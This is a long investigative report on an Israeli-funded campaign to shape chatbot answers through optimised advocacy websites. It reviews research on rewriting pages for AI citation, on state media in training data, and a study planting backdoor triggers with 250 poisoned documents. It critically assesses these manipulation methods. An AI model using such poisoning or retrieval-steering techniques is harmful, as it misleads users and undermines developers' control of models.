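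Rewriting a page can also make it less likely to appear in the search results from which a chatbot picks its citations. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system with 171,003 web pages, in which rewritten pages had to be retrieved and ranked again. According to Martinez's summary of their figures, rewriting only the main text cut the pages' presence in the top 20 search results by about 9%, their presence in the top ten after reordering by 16%, and citations by 6%. The first stage of the search relied on matching words, so some rewrites probably removed words that people were searching for. Improving titles, headings and page descriptions helped to offset these losses.

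Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested current chatbots on live web pages in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product page for each, the original and five rewrites, each made with a different method. They then asked ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok to rank the six versions.

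One method, called CORE, produced the top-ranked page for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with 17% expected by chance. The researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve the CORE pages, which may have inflated CORE's result on ChatGPT, but it also won clearly on the other two chatbots. So rewriting a page can strongly affect how current chatbots rank it once they read it. It doesn't always work, though. Any two of the chatbots agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of brands, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, ranked CORE last on average.

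The experiment's conditions also made it easier for the pages to influence the answers. The researchers gave the chatbots the pages' addresses, and nobody else had written about the invented products, whereas a page about Israel has to compete with decades of journalism and scholarship. Kong and colleagues' software for checking accuracy flagged all 80 product descriptions that the "add statistics" method had rewritten, because they contained numbers that the product specifications didn't support.

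None of the 45 studies in Martinez's review, which runs to July 2026, showed that rewriting a page has a lasting effect, across several chatbots, on whether they *find* it. There is much better evidence that rewriting affects what chatbots do with a page once they have found it. The ordinary search engine optimisation in the contract for Israel's campaign may therefore matter more than any special technique for chatbots. Market Brew's software is at least aimed at getting pages found.

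### Can published text change a model's opinions?

Training data already contains text from governments that publish on a far larger scale. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and looked for matching text in CulturaX, an open set of training data. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with the articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread more widely across the web.

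To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, a fairly small open model. Training on 6,400 state-scripted articles made its answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect.

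The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. Human judges rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China as more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language if the country had less press freedom. These comparisons can't prove that state media caused the difference, since people who write in different languages may hold different views. The Llama 2 experiment makes state media's influence a much more plausible explanation.

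This is the best evidence that published text can change the opinions a model expresses on a disputed political subject, but it is weaker evidence that Israel's campaign could do the same. The model was trained on the 6,400 articles in a concentrated batch after its main training, and it had seen relatively little Chinese. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. Clock Tower X can repeat phrases, but it is publishing on around a dozen websites in English, a language with an enormous amount of other writing about Israel.

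The campaign could benefit as publishers block the programs that collect web pages. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in common training sets, although these made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, most sharply after independent publishers began blocking these programs. If newspapers keep blocking them, free advocacy pages will make up a larger share of the pages that remain available, at least for AI companies that don't pay publishers for access.

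### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study cited in some coverage of Israel's campaign, suggests that a few hundred documents are enough to corrupt a model. The study, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, is sound, but it doesn't show that a few hundred web pages could change how a chatbot portrays Israel.

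The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally.

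Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of documents the attacker controlled, rather than their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to corrupt. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The finding also held for other triggered behaviours, such as switching from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

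Ordinary text presumably almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the model learns what should follow it almost entirely from the 250 documents, which fill something like a data void in the training set. Israel, by contrast, is a debated subject whose name appears in a vast number of documents, and these would dilute the effect of 250 more.

A backdoor would also do little for a publicity campaign, because it affects only people who type the trigger. If the campaign chose a phrase that many people already use, other documents would contain it too, and the advantage would shrink. Souly and colleagues didn't test how many documents it takes to change a model's view of a well-known subject. The Llama 2 experiment, which did measure opinion, used thousands of articles under conditions that no outside publisher could arrange.

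## How did Parscale's team test what chatbots would pick up?

Parscale's team created a "fake AI platform" and tested whether it drew on content from the campaign's websites, according to Axios. Market Brew, which did the technical work, was building imitations of search engines long before ChatGPT existed. Nobody has published the fake platform's design. The closest guide to it is Market Brew's own description of the software it sells.

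### Market Brew's model of a search engine

Website owners can see where Google ranks their pages but not how it arrived at the ranking. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, described a system to help with this in a patent application published in 2009. According to Market Brew's history of the patent, the system crawls a website, scores its pages and links, and lets the owner trace a score back to its causes. The owner can then change the site, have the system crawl it again and compare the scores. The original system left out some signals, such as how long visitors stay on a page.

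*Automated Search Engine Optimization* (Stouffer, 2015), a later patent application, described changing a page's ranking by modifying its content, links and metadata (information about a page that visitors don't normally see). Market Brew has called its product "a kind of Google Simulator". The Marketing AI Institute, which writes about AI for marketers, described it as a way to predict how changes to a website would affect its ranking.

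The current software scores each page on many factors and gives each factor a weight. Market Brew's customer manual lists 41 of them. Some count the words that a page shares with a search query, and others measure links, loading speed or repetition. Several compare meanings. For these, the software cuts a page into passages of 700 characters, a little over 100 words, and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the query and then calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

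similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the embedding of the passage and b is the embedding of the query. A result near 1 means the passage and the query are about much the same thing. One factor uses the best-matching passage on the page, and another uses the average of all the passages.

Market Brew estimates how much each factor should count by looking for weights that reproduce a real search engine's results for one query. Stouffer wrote in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, that finding the best combination of thousands of parameters is "astronomically expensive". His company therefore uses particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. In the standard form of this method, software starts with many random sets of weights and checks how closely the ranking from each set matches the real ranking. It then moves each set towards the best weights found so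 far by that set and by any set. After many rounds, the sets usually settle on weights that fit well.

A model that closely fits a search engine's rankings can still mislead. Suppose the search engine ranks three existing pages in the order B, A, C, and the model uses only two factors, matching words and links. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Page | Words | Links | Score with 42% of the weight on words | Score with 57% of the weight on words |
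|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5.52 | 6.42 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.58 | 6.43 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 5.48 | 4.58 |
| New page | 10 | 2 | 5.36 | 6.56 |

Both sets of weights rank the existing pages correctly, but one puts the new page last and the other puts it first. Market Brew fits 41 factors to the results for a single query, which leaves much more room for this kind of error. In the manual, the company warns customers not to treat one calibrated model as the truth. It advises them to compare at least three to five models, built from different pages and queries, and to act on the recommendations that recur.

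### The imitation AI platform

Axios reported that the team designed the websites' content to match how platforms like ChatGPT "think" and simulated what those platforms would be most likely to show. Axios didn't explain how the simulation worked. The team may have used Market Brew's standard product, which has a command called "Simulate a ChatGPT Search", or built its own tool. A fuller simulation would also have had a language model write an answer from the pages it found.

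Other Market Brew tools would suit the job. One finds the passages on a page that best match a question. Another checks whether the page covers related questions that an AI system may also consider, which is useful because ChatGPT often turns one question into several searches. Israel's other contractors can buy similar help. The company Piro built the Hanover Institute's website with res.ai, a service that, according to Porath, analyses how chatbots find sources and shows customers how to write content that chatbots are likely to cite.

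The team concluded from its tests that AI platforms were most likely to pick up information that was well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organised. The finding on organisation fits Market Brew's method well, since a passage that sticks to one point will usually match a question more closely than one that covers several. The findings on sourcing and tone are harder to explain. None of the 41 factors in the manual measures tone, so that finding probably came from a language model that read the pages, if it came from a test at all.

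None of the factors measures whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, either. The closest one measures the link authority of the pages a page links to. Another, the "Expertise Factor", gives credit for features such as a glossary and a hierarchical layout. If the imitation platform used similar measures, a false claim with a link to a respected website could score as well as a true one.

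Market Brew's measures may also help explain why the campaign has so many websites. The software scores how closely a site keeps to its core subject, so a site only about law or only about trade would score higher than one that covered everything to do with Israel. It also compares pages within a site and penalises those that are too alike, which is a reason to spread similar material across several sites. The team may have had other reasons, such as making the campaign look like several independent organisations.

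### What a simulation can show about real chatbots

A simulation is good for comparing drafts. It can show that one version of a page answers a question more directly than another, or that a page's title has little to do with its contents. These faults would probably hurt a page in any search system, and a team can find them in a simulation without waiting for a real search engine to index the changes.

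Market Brew's simulated search is much less useful for predicting whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will use the page, because it returns results only from the websites in its model. A campaign page could rank first among those sites and still never appear in a search of the whole web, where getting found is the hardest step.

A model of a chatbot also has less data to calibrate against than a model of Google. Google displays an ordered list of results, which a model can try to reproduce, while a chatbot displays at most the pages it cites, not the ones it found and rejected. Market Brew advertises that it can match any search engine's algorithm, "from Google to LLM platforms", and according to its manual, customers can enter their own list of web addresses as the target. A team could presumably enter the links from ChatGPT's answers, but a few links are little data for estimating dozens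 of weights.

Market Brew acknowledges in the manual that some of its models will never calibrate well, partly because its ranking data and its copies of the pages can be two or three months apart. Even a well-calibrated model goes out of date. Market Brew's *Release Notes* for June 2025 announced a feature that shows rankings from the last calibration next to the current ones, so customers can see how far the results have moved.

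AI companies also make changes. In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, Anthropic said that Claude relies on third-party infrastructure to search the web, so results can vary at any given time. Anthropic also said it reviews cases in which users were shown low-quality sources and tries to make them rarer. If it judged the campaign's pages to be low-quality, their success in reaching users could lead Anthropic to act against them, which a simulation calibrated on past results could not predict.

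The team's own test has another weakness if, as seems likely, it used the same simulation to design the pages and to check them. A good score would then show only that the pages suited the simulation, not that real chatbots would pick them up. A single simulation also can't represent ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all at once, since they disagreed with one another in the experiment by Kong and colleagues.

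### The claim of success

Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" with popular AI systems but has published no data. It may well have relevant data, because a website's server logs normally record visits from AI companies' programs. But a visit doesn't mean that a chatbot cited the page, and even a cited page may add nothing to the answer. "Success" could mean anything from a few citations to a lasting change in how chatbots describe Israel.

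Visitor numbers are a poor measure of the sites' success because people were not their main audience. Most of the sites have only a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute.

To support its claim, the team would have to question the real chatbots. It could choose 100 questions about Israel and randomly pick half as subjects for new pages. Before publishing anything, it would ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all 100 questions many times, always in a new conversation and never in the websites' wording. Some weeks after publication, it would repeat the process, count the citations, and ask people who didn't know when each answer was written to rate how favourable it was to Israel.

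Suppose the share of favourable answers rose from 30% to 38% on the questions with new pages, and from 30% to 35% on the others. The pages' effect would be about three percentage points rather than eight, because the chatbots' answers were changing anyway. The team would need thousands of answers to tell an effect that small from chance, but collecting them would cost very little compared with the $4.5 million a month in Clock Tower X's latest work order.

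An independent test would be stronger evidence. Parscale's firm is an investor in Market Brew, so he stands to gain as both a contractor and an investor if clients believe the software works. Axios did not report the size or date of the investment. Reporters and researchers have since run their own tests, with conflicting results.

### Stouffer's account and the contract's promise

Stouffer told Axios that the work was less about changing the conversation than "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of it". That is a more modest description than the "framing results" promised in the contract, because framing also includes which facts come first in an answer, which are left out and what words are used for them.

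Stouffer is right about how Market Brew's tool works. It recommends changes to a customer's own pages, which then compete with everyone else's, but it can't alter Google's or OpenAI's systems. Early reports, as summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create 'pro-Israel' content*, suggested instead that Clock Tower X would use the tool to adjust algorithms. The centre asked Market Brew about the reports in October 2025 and got no reply.

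But being "eligible" matters more than Stouffer's wording suggests, because what a chatbot reads can change what it concludes, as Li and colleagues found with state media. Accurate pages can have a similar effect. If someone asks why food ran short in Gaza and the chatbot finds an extra page about armed groups stealing aid, its answer could give more space to theft and less to Israeli restrictions than it otherwise would, even if every sentence on that page is true.

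Stouffer was talking about what Market Brew can influence, while the contract describes the result that Israel wants. That result also depends on the search engine's ranking, what other publishers have written and the model's training. Clock Tower X controls none of these, so nobody on Parscale's team can guarantee what the contract promises. Stouffer's modest version is convenient for a vendor because it makes the product sound less manipulative and makes the company less accountable if chatbots' answers stay the same.

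### Monitoring public concerns

The campaign also gathers information about what Americans think. The first contract required a report on public sentiment, and Parscale has said he wants to tell the Israeli government about people's concerns.

Eyesover, the Parscale company that received money from the Israel contract, may do some of this monitoring, although The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) doesn't describe its work. Market Brew's manual describes a tool called EyesOver Social Media Monitoring, which looks for subjects people are discussing before they show up in web search data. The tool very probably comes from Parscale's company, given its name and his investment in Market Brew, though neither source makes the connection.

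Market Brew's software draws ideas for new pages from five sources, including EyesOver, news stories, data on popular searches and questions people ask on a customer's website. A tool called Launchpad ranks the ideas and compares them with what the customer's site already covers.

For Israel's campaign, this could be a quick way to find data voids. EyesOver might detect a new complaint about Israel spreading on social media, and Launchpad might show that none of the campaign's pages dealt with it. The team could then publish a reply before many others had written about the subject. There is no direct evidence that Parscale's team works this way, but the tools would allow it. The team could also get information from SparkFire, whose software analyses and stores its text conversations with Americans.

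It isn't known what Clock Tower X passes on to Israel. A summary of common worries would be ordinary market research, but records of what named Americans wrote would be far more serious, and no published evidence shows that the company has sent any. FARA filings are unlikely to settle the question, because the law requires agents to file copies of what they distribute to Americans but not of what they report to their clients.

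## What do the campaign's websites say, and is it accurate?

Clock Tower X runs at least eleven websites for Israel, each with its own name, slogan and subject. They look like independent organisations at first glance, according to the Washington Examiner, but each has the disclosure label. The audiences in this table are guesses based on each site's content.

| Website | Subject | Likely audience |
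|---|---|---|
| Allyvia | How the alliance with Israel benefits Americans | Voters who doubt that it does |
| Econora | Trade and investment | People interested in business |
| Innovascope | Israeli technology and medicine | People interested in science and technology |
| Culturavia | Religious and cultural ties | Christians |
| Paxpoint | Israel's pursuit of peace | People who see Israel as an obstacle to peace |
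| Compassion Pulse | The human cost of war, blamed on Israel's enemies | People worried about civilians |
| Justorium | International law | People following legal accusations against Israel |
| Cognitura | How radical groups recruit members | Students, teachers and researchers |
| FactSignal | Replies to criticism of Israel | People checking a claim |
| Feeding You Fiction | Videos attacking press coverage of Gaza | Social media users |
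| The Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran's government | Supporters of a tough policy on Iran |

The Washington Examiner counted eleven sites in March 2026, and Axios counted nine a month later. Both counts can be right. FactSignal's pages list eight sister sites at the bottom, which makes nine with FactSignal. The list leaves out Feeding You Fiction and The Truth About Iran, which seem to rely more on videos and advertisements than on articles, so Axios may have counted only the sites with plenty of text for chatbots to find.

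Poulson also counted nine, but he was counting brands, so he included the video channel Allies for Peace and left out Compassion Pulse and Cognitura. By June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) was sending emails that promoted a website for Allies for Peace too, which would bring the total to twelve.

### What a typical page looks like

The copies that Clock Tower X files with the Justice Department show the pages as they looked at the time. A FactSignal article from May 2026, "Engineering a Narrative: How the Gaza Famine Story Took Shape Before the Facts", is typical. It gives its conclusion in the first paragraph, followed by a table of contents, five "Key Takeaways", several short sections with headings, a conclusion and four footnotes with links. The disclosure label is at the very bottom, though some of the other sites also have it at the top. The list of sister sites is headed "Friends for Peace",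 the name that the Alabama woman saw on a text message in January.

Some articles also list frequently asked questions, such as "How does Israel's AI innovation impact US companies and local markets?" on Innovascope. By the summer, some articles had questions as titles, such as Allyvia's "What Does 'Open-Air Prison' Mean?" This format suits retrieval because the page contains both a question that users are likely to ask and its answer.

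The footnotes make the articles look well researched, but most cite sources that favour Israel. The four in the famine article cite an Israeli security think tank, the Israeli government, the American publication The Free Press and HonestReporting, which monitors the media for bias against Israel. Six of the seven footnotes in an Innovascope article about AI in the war with Iran cite Israeli newspapers, the same think tank or a former Israeli diplomat's website.

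Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute, and the video on Allyvia's home page had 364 views when Poulson checked. On a Paxpoint page filed in March 2026, the "Terms of Use" link led to the placeholder telephone number 123-456-7890. The home page in Clock Tower X's *Feeding You Fiction* (2025) had a sign-up form that required an email address and a phone number, which shows that at least one site was meant to attract human visitors.

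### From the alliance to the war with Iran

In late 2025 about half of the sites promoted the alliance through trade, technology, faith and security. Most of the others were about Gaza. Feeding You Fiction told visitors that the press was hiding the truth about Hamas, while Paxpoint presented a gas deal with Egypt as a step towards peace. Some articles were much harsher than the sites' slogans. In December, Culturavia, which claims to celebrate cultural ties, published "Why Palestinianism Conflicts With Christian Moral Teaching".

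Poulson quotes Justorium's conclusion, from early January 2026, that Wikipedia articles on Israel and Gaza "show signs of coordinated bias and manipulation". Wikipedia is an obvious target for a campaign aimed at chatbots because AI developers commonly train on it and search engines rank it highly. Two weeks later, Clock Tower X's *A Ceasefire Used as a Weapon* (2026), published on Justorium, accused Hamas of rebuilding tunnels and weapons sites during the ceasefire. The article relied heavily on Israeli military officials.

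The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, and within days the sites were publishing a stream of articles supporting the war. Sludge found one that described the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights. Another presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable result of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979. Others linked anti-war protesters to funding networks connected with the Chinese Communist Party. The Washington Examiner found hundreds of pages' worth of articles from the first weeks of the war.

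One article claimed that Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes. Some may well have, but a few examples can't show what Iranians in general thought, and nobody could have carried out a reliable survey in a country under bombardment.

Most sites covered the war as it related to their own subjects. Econora wrote about Iran's oil exports and frozen bank assets, and Innovascope wrote about Israeli AI systems that helped pick targets. Culturavia, whose audience is largely Christian, published Clock Tower X's *Hezbollah's Abuse of Christian Sites* (2026), which accused Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, of building military facilities beneath churches.

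Cognitura strayed furthest from its subject. In *Anti-Israel Activism, Chinese Influence, and the Fight Over America's AI Infrastructure* (2026), Clock Tower X linked opponents of American data centres to anti-Israel protesters and to money from a businessman in Shanghai, though it conceded that such claims "remain politically charged and controversial".

The campaign's messages also contradict each other. In January and May, articles on Justorium and Paxpoint warned that Hamas was keeping its weapons and could attack again. But a social media graphic for Cognitura, dated 27 July in Clock Tower X's *Calendar List View Export* (2026), said that Hamas had switched "from deadly attacks" to spreading narratives inside Western institutions.

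### Palestinian payments to prisoners

Some of the articles are largely accurate. Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026), published on Paxpoint in March, is about the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. It argues that the Authority promised to stop paying prisoners convicted of terrorism and the families of attackers, but kept paying them under a different arrangement.

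The background is accurate. The Authority did pay more to prisoners with longer sentences, and in 2018 Congress passed the Taylor Force Act, which restricts some American aid while such payments continue. The sources are also better than usual, since the article links to the law and to Al Jazeera, a Qatari broadcaster that Israel's government regards as hostile.

The article's main weakness is that it mentions the Authority's biggest reform only in the frequently asked questions at the end. In February 2025 the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, issued a decree replacing the old system with welfare based on need. The main text describes promises from 2021 and 2022 but not the decree. The frequently asked questions also include some of the best evidence for the article's argument, a statement by the European Commission that it "profoundly regrets" later payments.

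The article also describes the recipients too narrowly. The old system paid convicted attackers and their families, but also people Israel had detained without trial and the families of bystanders. Even so, a chatbot that repeated the article's main claim would not badly mislead its users.

### Famine in Gaza

FactSignal's famine article is much less reliable. It claims that aid groups and the media promoted the idea of a famine "before conclusive data supported it". There is some truth in this for 2024. That March, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the UN-backed system for grading hunger emergencies, warned that famine was imminent in northern Gaza, but in June it concluded that the available evidence did not show that one was under way.

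But in August 2025 the IPC confirmed a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. FactSignal's article leaves this out, although it cites Israel's December 2025 response to a later IPC report. That report found that no part of Gaza was still in famine after the ceasefire had let in more food. The article links to Israel's response but not to any IPC report. It could accurately have said that the famine had ended, but it leaves the impression that there may never have been one.

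The article also criticises others for leaving out Hamas's influence over the distribution of aid, which is reasonable to include. But it leaves out Israel's own restrictions, including about eleven weeks from March to May 2025 when Israel let no food into Gaza. Clock Tower X's *Aid Convoys and Civilian Protection* (2025), on Compassion Pulse, claimed that Israel "continued significant humanitarian operations" during the two years of war, which is hard to reconcile with those eleven weeks.

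### Gaza's journalists

According to the Quincy Institute, another article, "The Reality Behind Gaza's 'Journalists': Terror Ties, Propaganda, and the Laws of War", claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations.

The likely source is *About 60% of the Gazans Classified as Journalists and Other Media Personnel*, a December 2025 study by the Meir Amit Center, an Israeli terrorism research centre. The centre examined 266 Palestinians who died in the war and whom others had identified as journalists or media workers. It concluded that about 60% of them belonged to or were affiliated with Hamas or other armed groups.

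The centre counted people with propaganda duties as "affiliated", as well as fighters and commanders, The Media Line explained. Hamas has governed Gaza since 2007 and runs its own media, so a cameraman for a Hamas television channel could count as affiliated even if he had never held a weapon. Under the laws of war, he would still be a civilian unless he took a direct part in the fighting. The American lobby group AIPAC blurred this distinction in *Gaza "Journalists" Exposed* (2026), which said that by one estimate more than 60% were "in fact combatants".

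The study also covers only journalists who died. If Israel deliberately attacked some of them because it believed they belonged to Hamas, people with links to Hamas would make up a larger share of the dead than of Gaza's journalists as a whole. The 60% figure therefore can't support a claim about most journalists in Gaza.

The evidence for part of the accusation has since grown stronger. In June 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press freedom group, began reviewing its list of journalists killed in the war, after Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had published obituaries describing some of the people on it as their fighters. By late July a second major watchdog had removed names from its own list, according to The Algemeiner's *Second Major Watchdog Removes Gaza Journalist Death-List Entries* (2026). Because the obituaries come from the armed groups themselves, they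 are good evidence that some people on the lists were fighters. But the Meir Amit Center's follow-up report profiled only 23 people, far fewer than the roughly 160 who would make up 60% of 266.

There is also reason to be careful with accusations from the Israeli military. *Israel created unit to link Gaza journalists with Hamas* summarises a report by the magazine +972 that the military had set up a unit to find journalists it could portray as terrorists. Three unnamed intelligence sources told the magazine that the motive was public relations rather than security. This is hard to check because the sources are anonymous, but if they are right, each accusation needs evidence that outsiders can examine.

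### The killing of Hind Rajab

The Quincy Institute also describes an article that casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl (some reports say six). On 29 January 2024, she and six relatives were driving away from a home in Gaza City when they came under fire. For three hours, Hind pleaded by phone with the Palestine Red Crescent Society for help. Rescuers reached the car 12 days later and found her and her relatives dead, along with two paramedics who had gone to save her.

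Nobody seriously disputes that Hind died in the car, but there is disagreement about who fired on it. The research group Forensic Architecture (2024), working with the audio specialists Earshot and journalists from Al Jazeera, studied satellite images, damage to the car and recordings of the calls. They counted 335 bullet holes, mostly on the car's right side, and concluded that an Israeli tank had probably fired the shots. According to Middle East Eye, they found it "not plausible" that the crew could not see the children inside. The Washington Post and other news organisations also concluded that Israeli tank fire was responsible, as noted in Palestine Cinema's *The Voice of Hind Rajab*.

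Israel's military denies responsibility, and Dawn's *Investigation shows Israeli tank had ‘clear view’ of car* (2024) reports both the denial and the investigation that challenges it. Zlochin's *The shape-shifting story of Hind Rajab* also disputes the investigation, arguing that the investigators overlooked signs of crossfire and relied on a recording whose origin is in doubt. An unreliable recording would weaken their analysis of the gunfire heard on it, but it would not explain the holes in the car. The many shots from one side fit a single source of fire better than crossfire.

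No court has ruled on the case. Campaigners have sent the International Criminal Court evidence that names the Israeli unit and commander they hold responsible, but the court had issued no warrant or finding when Ibraaz's *On The Voice of Hind Rajab* appeared. An accurate web page could include Israel's denial and the lack of a court ruling. It would also have to say that several investigations blame an Israeli tank, and that the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for crossfire.

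### An American nuclear plant in Israel

In February 2026, Allyvia published Clock Tower X's *A Strategic Power Move*, which claimed that the United States was building a nuclear power plant in Israel to supply AI data centres. Such a project would be major news, but the filed copy has no footnotes, gives no location for the plant and cites no official announcement. The article traces the idea to a December meeting between Trump and Netanyahu, but a discussion there does not show that construction had begun. A month later, Innovascope published a long article on powering Israel's data centres that did not mention an American reactor.

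The article correctly says that Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that American law severely restricts nuclear exports to it. But it also claims that the plant would be under "American sovereignty", like an embassy or a military base. Embassies and overseas bases have special legal protections, but the land still belongs to the host country.

A claim like this could mislead a chatbot most easily, because little other information is available about a reactor that may not exist.

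### Parscale's defence

Parscale has defended the campaign as an answer to false claims by Iran, and told the Washington Examiner that making sure AI systems have accurate information is "ethical and critical". Iran does spread false claims, and correcting them is reasonable. But many of the articles are not about Iranian claims. The famine article argues against aid organisations, Justorium's January article against Wikipedia's editors, and Cognitura's article against American climate activists.

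He also argued that the facts on the sites are "fully aligned with longstanding U.S. policy". A claim can match American policy and still be false, and the sites don't always match it. In January, Clock Tower X (2026) published an Allyvia article about bills that would make American government documents use "Judea and Samaria", the biblical name that Israel's government prefers for the West Bank. The bills would be unnecessary if the name were already standard in those documents.

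In June the sites also defended Israel's decision to strike military targets in Iran, which Trump had opposed. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in response to Israel's bombing of Hezbollah in Beirut. Clock Tower X's *Israel Had No Choice* (2026), published on Justorium, argued that Israel had to strike back and complained of "international pressure" to hold off. One of its footnotes links to a Times of Israel report whose web address includes the words "trump-tells-netanyahu-not-to-retaliate", but *Israel Had No Choice* doesn't mention Trump's request.

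## Do chatbots cite or repeat the campaign's material?

At least two chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity, have cited the campaign's websites. The evidence, which comes from four news organisations, doesn't show how often they do so. The Washington Examiner and Axios looked for citations in March and April 2026 and found none. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that chatbots sometimes linked to Allyvia, the campaign's site about the alliance with Israel. Drop Site News published the fullest investigation, *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza*, on 28 July. The Quincy Institute posted the opening of that article on its own website, so its version is not a separate source.

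| Date in 2026 | Tester | Chatbots | Question | Number of tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Not given | Not given | No citations |
| April | Axios | ChatGPT | About Israel and Hamas, in one site's own wording | One search | No citations |
| July | Wall Street Journal, in Ynet's summary | Not named | Not given | Not given | Links "at times" to sites such as Allyvia |
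| July | Drop Site News | Perplexity | Whether more military cooperation with Israel is good for the US | One answer described | "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source |
| July | Drop Site News | Copilot | Not given | Not given | Cited campaign websites |
| July | Drop Site News | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot | The latest news from paxpoint.org | One result described for each | The first three mentioned Israel's sponsorship; Perplexity and Copilot did not |

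These results are compatible. The reporters who found nothing used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while Drop Site got its citations from Perplexity and Copilot. Chatbots use different search systems, so a page that ranks well in one can be missing from another. By July the sites had also been online longer and had more articles. Finding out which difference mattered would require asking all five chatbots the same questions on the same day, without naming any of the sites.

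The summary at the top of YAC News' October article also lists ChatGPT among the chatbots that have cited "the material". But that material includes reports from the Hanover Institute, the separate Israel-backed operation, and ChatGPT linked to some of those reports in a test for The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). YAC News says "at least two commercial chatbots" have cited Parscale's own sites, which matches Drop Site's findings.

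### Four claims that coverage runs together

Reports about the campaign tend to merge four claims: that a crawler collected a page, that a chatbot cited it, that the page changed the chatbot's answer, and that the answer changed a reader's mind. None of these guarantees the next. Developers may never use a page a crawler collected. A chatbot can cite a page for something it would have said anyway, and a reader can reject the answer. A page can also change an answer without being cited, if the model learned from it in training.

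The OECD's database of AI incidents has an example of this confusion. Its entry on the campaign, which an AI system wrote, records an incident on the grounds that chatbots' outputs "are directly affected by the campaign". The entry describes the hundreds of articles the campaign published and their purpose, but doesn't describe any chatbot answer that changed.

Democracy Now!'s *Drop Site News* (2026), a short item published two days after the investigation, reported that "one chatbot" had answered "Yes" and cited a campaign website, but it didn't name Perplexity or mention that three other chatbots had identified Israel as the sponsor of another campaign site.

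### Pages in Common Crawl

There is good evidence that crawlers have collected the campaign's pages. Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the investigation, explains how Drop Site looked for them in Common Crawl, the public web archive. Drop Site used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to query the archive and count how often the sites appeared in each monthly collection, then checked a sample of the results by hand.

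Common Crawl began archiving the sites early in 2026. It captured them hundreds of times between January and June, according to *গাজা হত্যাকাণ্ড ঢাকতে এআই মগজধোলাই*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Daily Naya Diganta based on Pakistani coverage of the study. The Guardian reported that seven of the sites appeared 294 times in the July index.

Common Crawl says a typical monthly collection has more than two billion pages, so the campaign's share in July was less than one page in 6.8 million. The counts are of captures rather than articles, so a page that Common Crawl collects every month from January to June adds six to the half-year total. Some captures may be of home pages or lists of links.

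Drop Site acknowledged that the pages were "a drop in the bucket of Common Crawl data" but cited research suggesting that very few documents can manipulate a chatbot. That research, the 250-document study, was about planting hidden triggers and did not test opinions on a well-known subject.

Developers also discard most of what they take from the archive. The developers of Olmo 3 kept about one document in 26. At that rate, about 11 of the 294 captures would reach a model. The rate might be higher for tidy English articles than for the average web page, but it would be lower for articles that are near-copies of one another.

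Common Crawl is still a sensible place to look. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, found that the developers of 30 of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had used filtered versions of it. But Drop Site's main example of Common Crawl's importance, GPT-3, is from 2020. The leading companies also run their own crawlers, so a page could reach a model without passing through Common Crawl.

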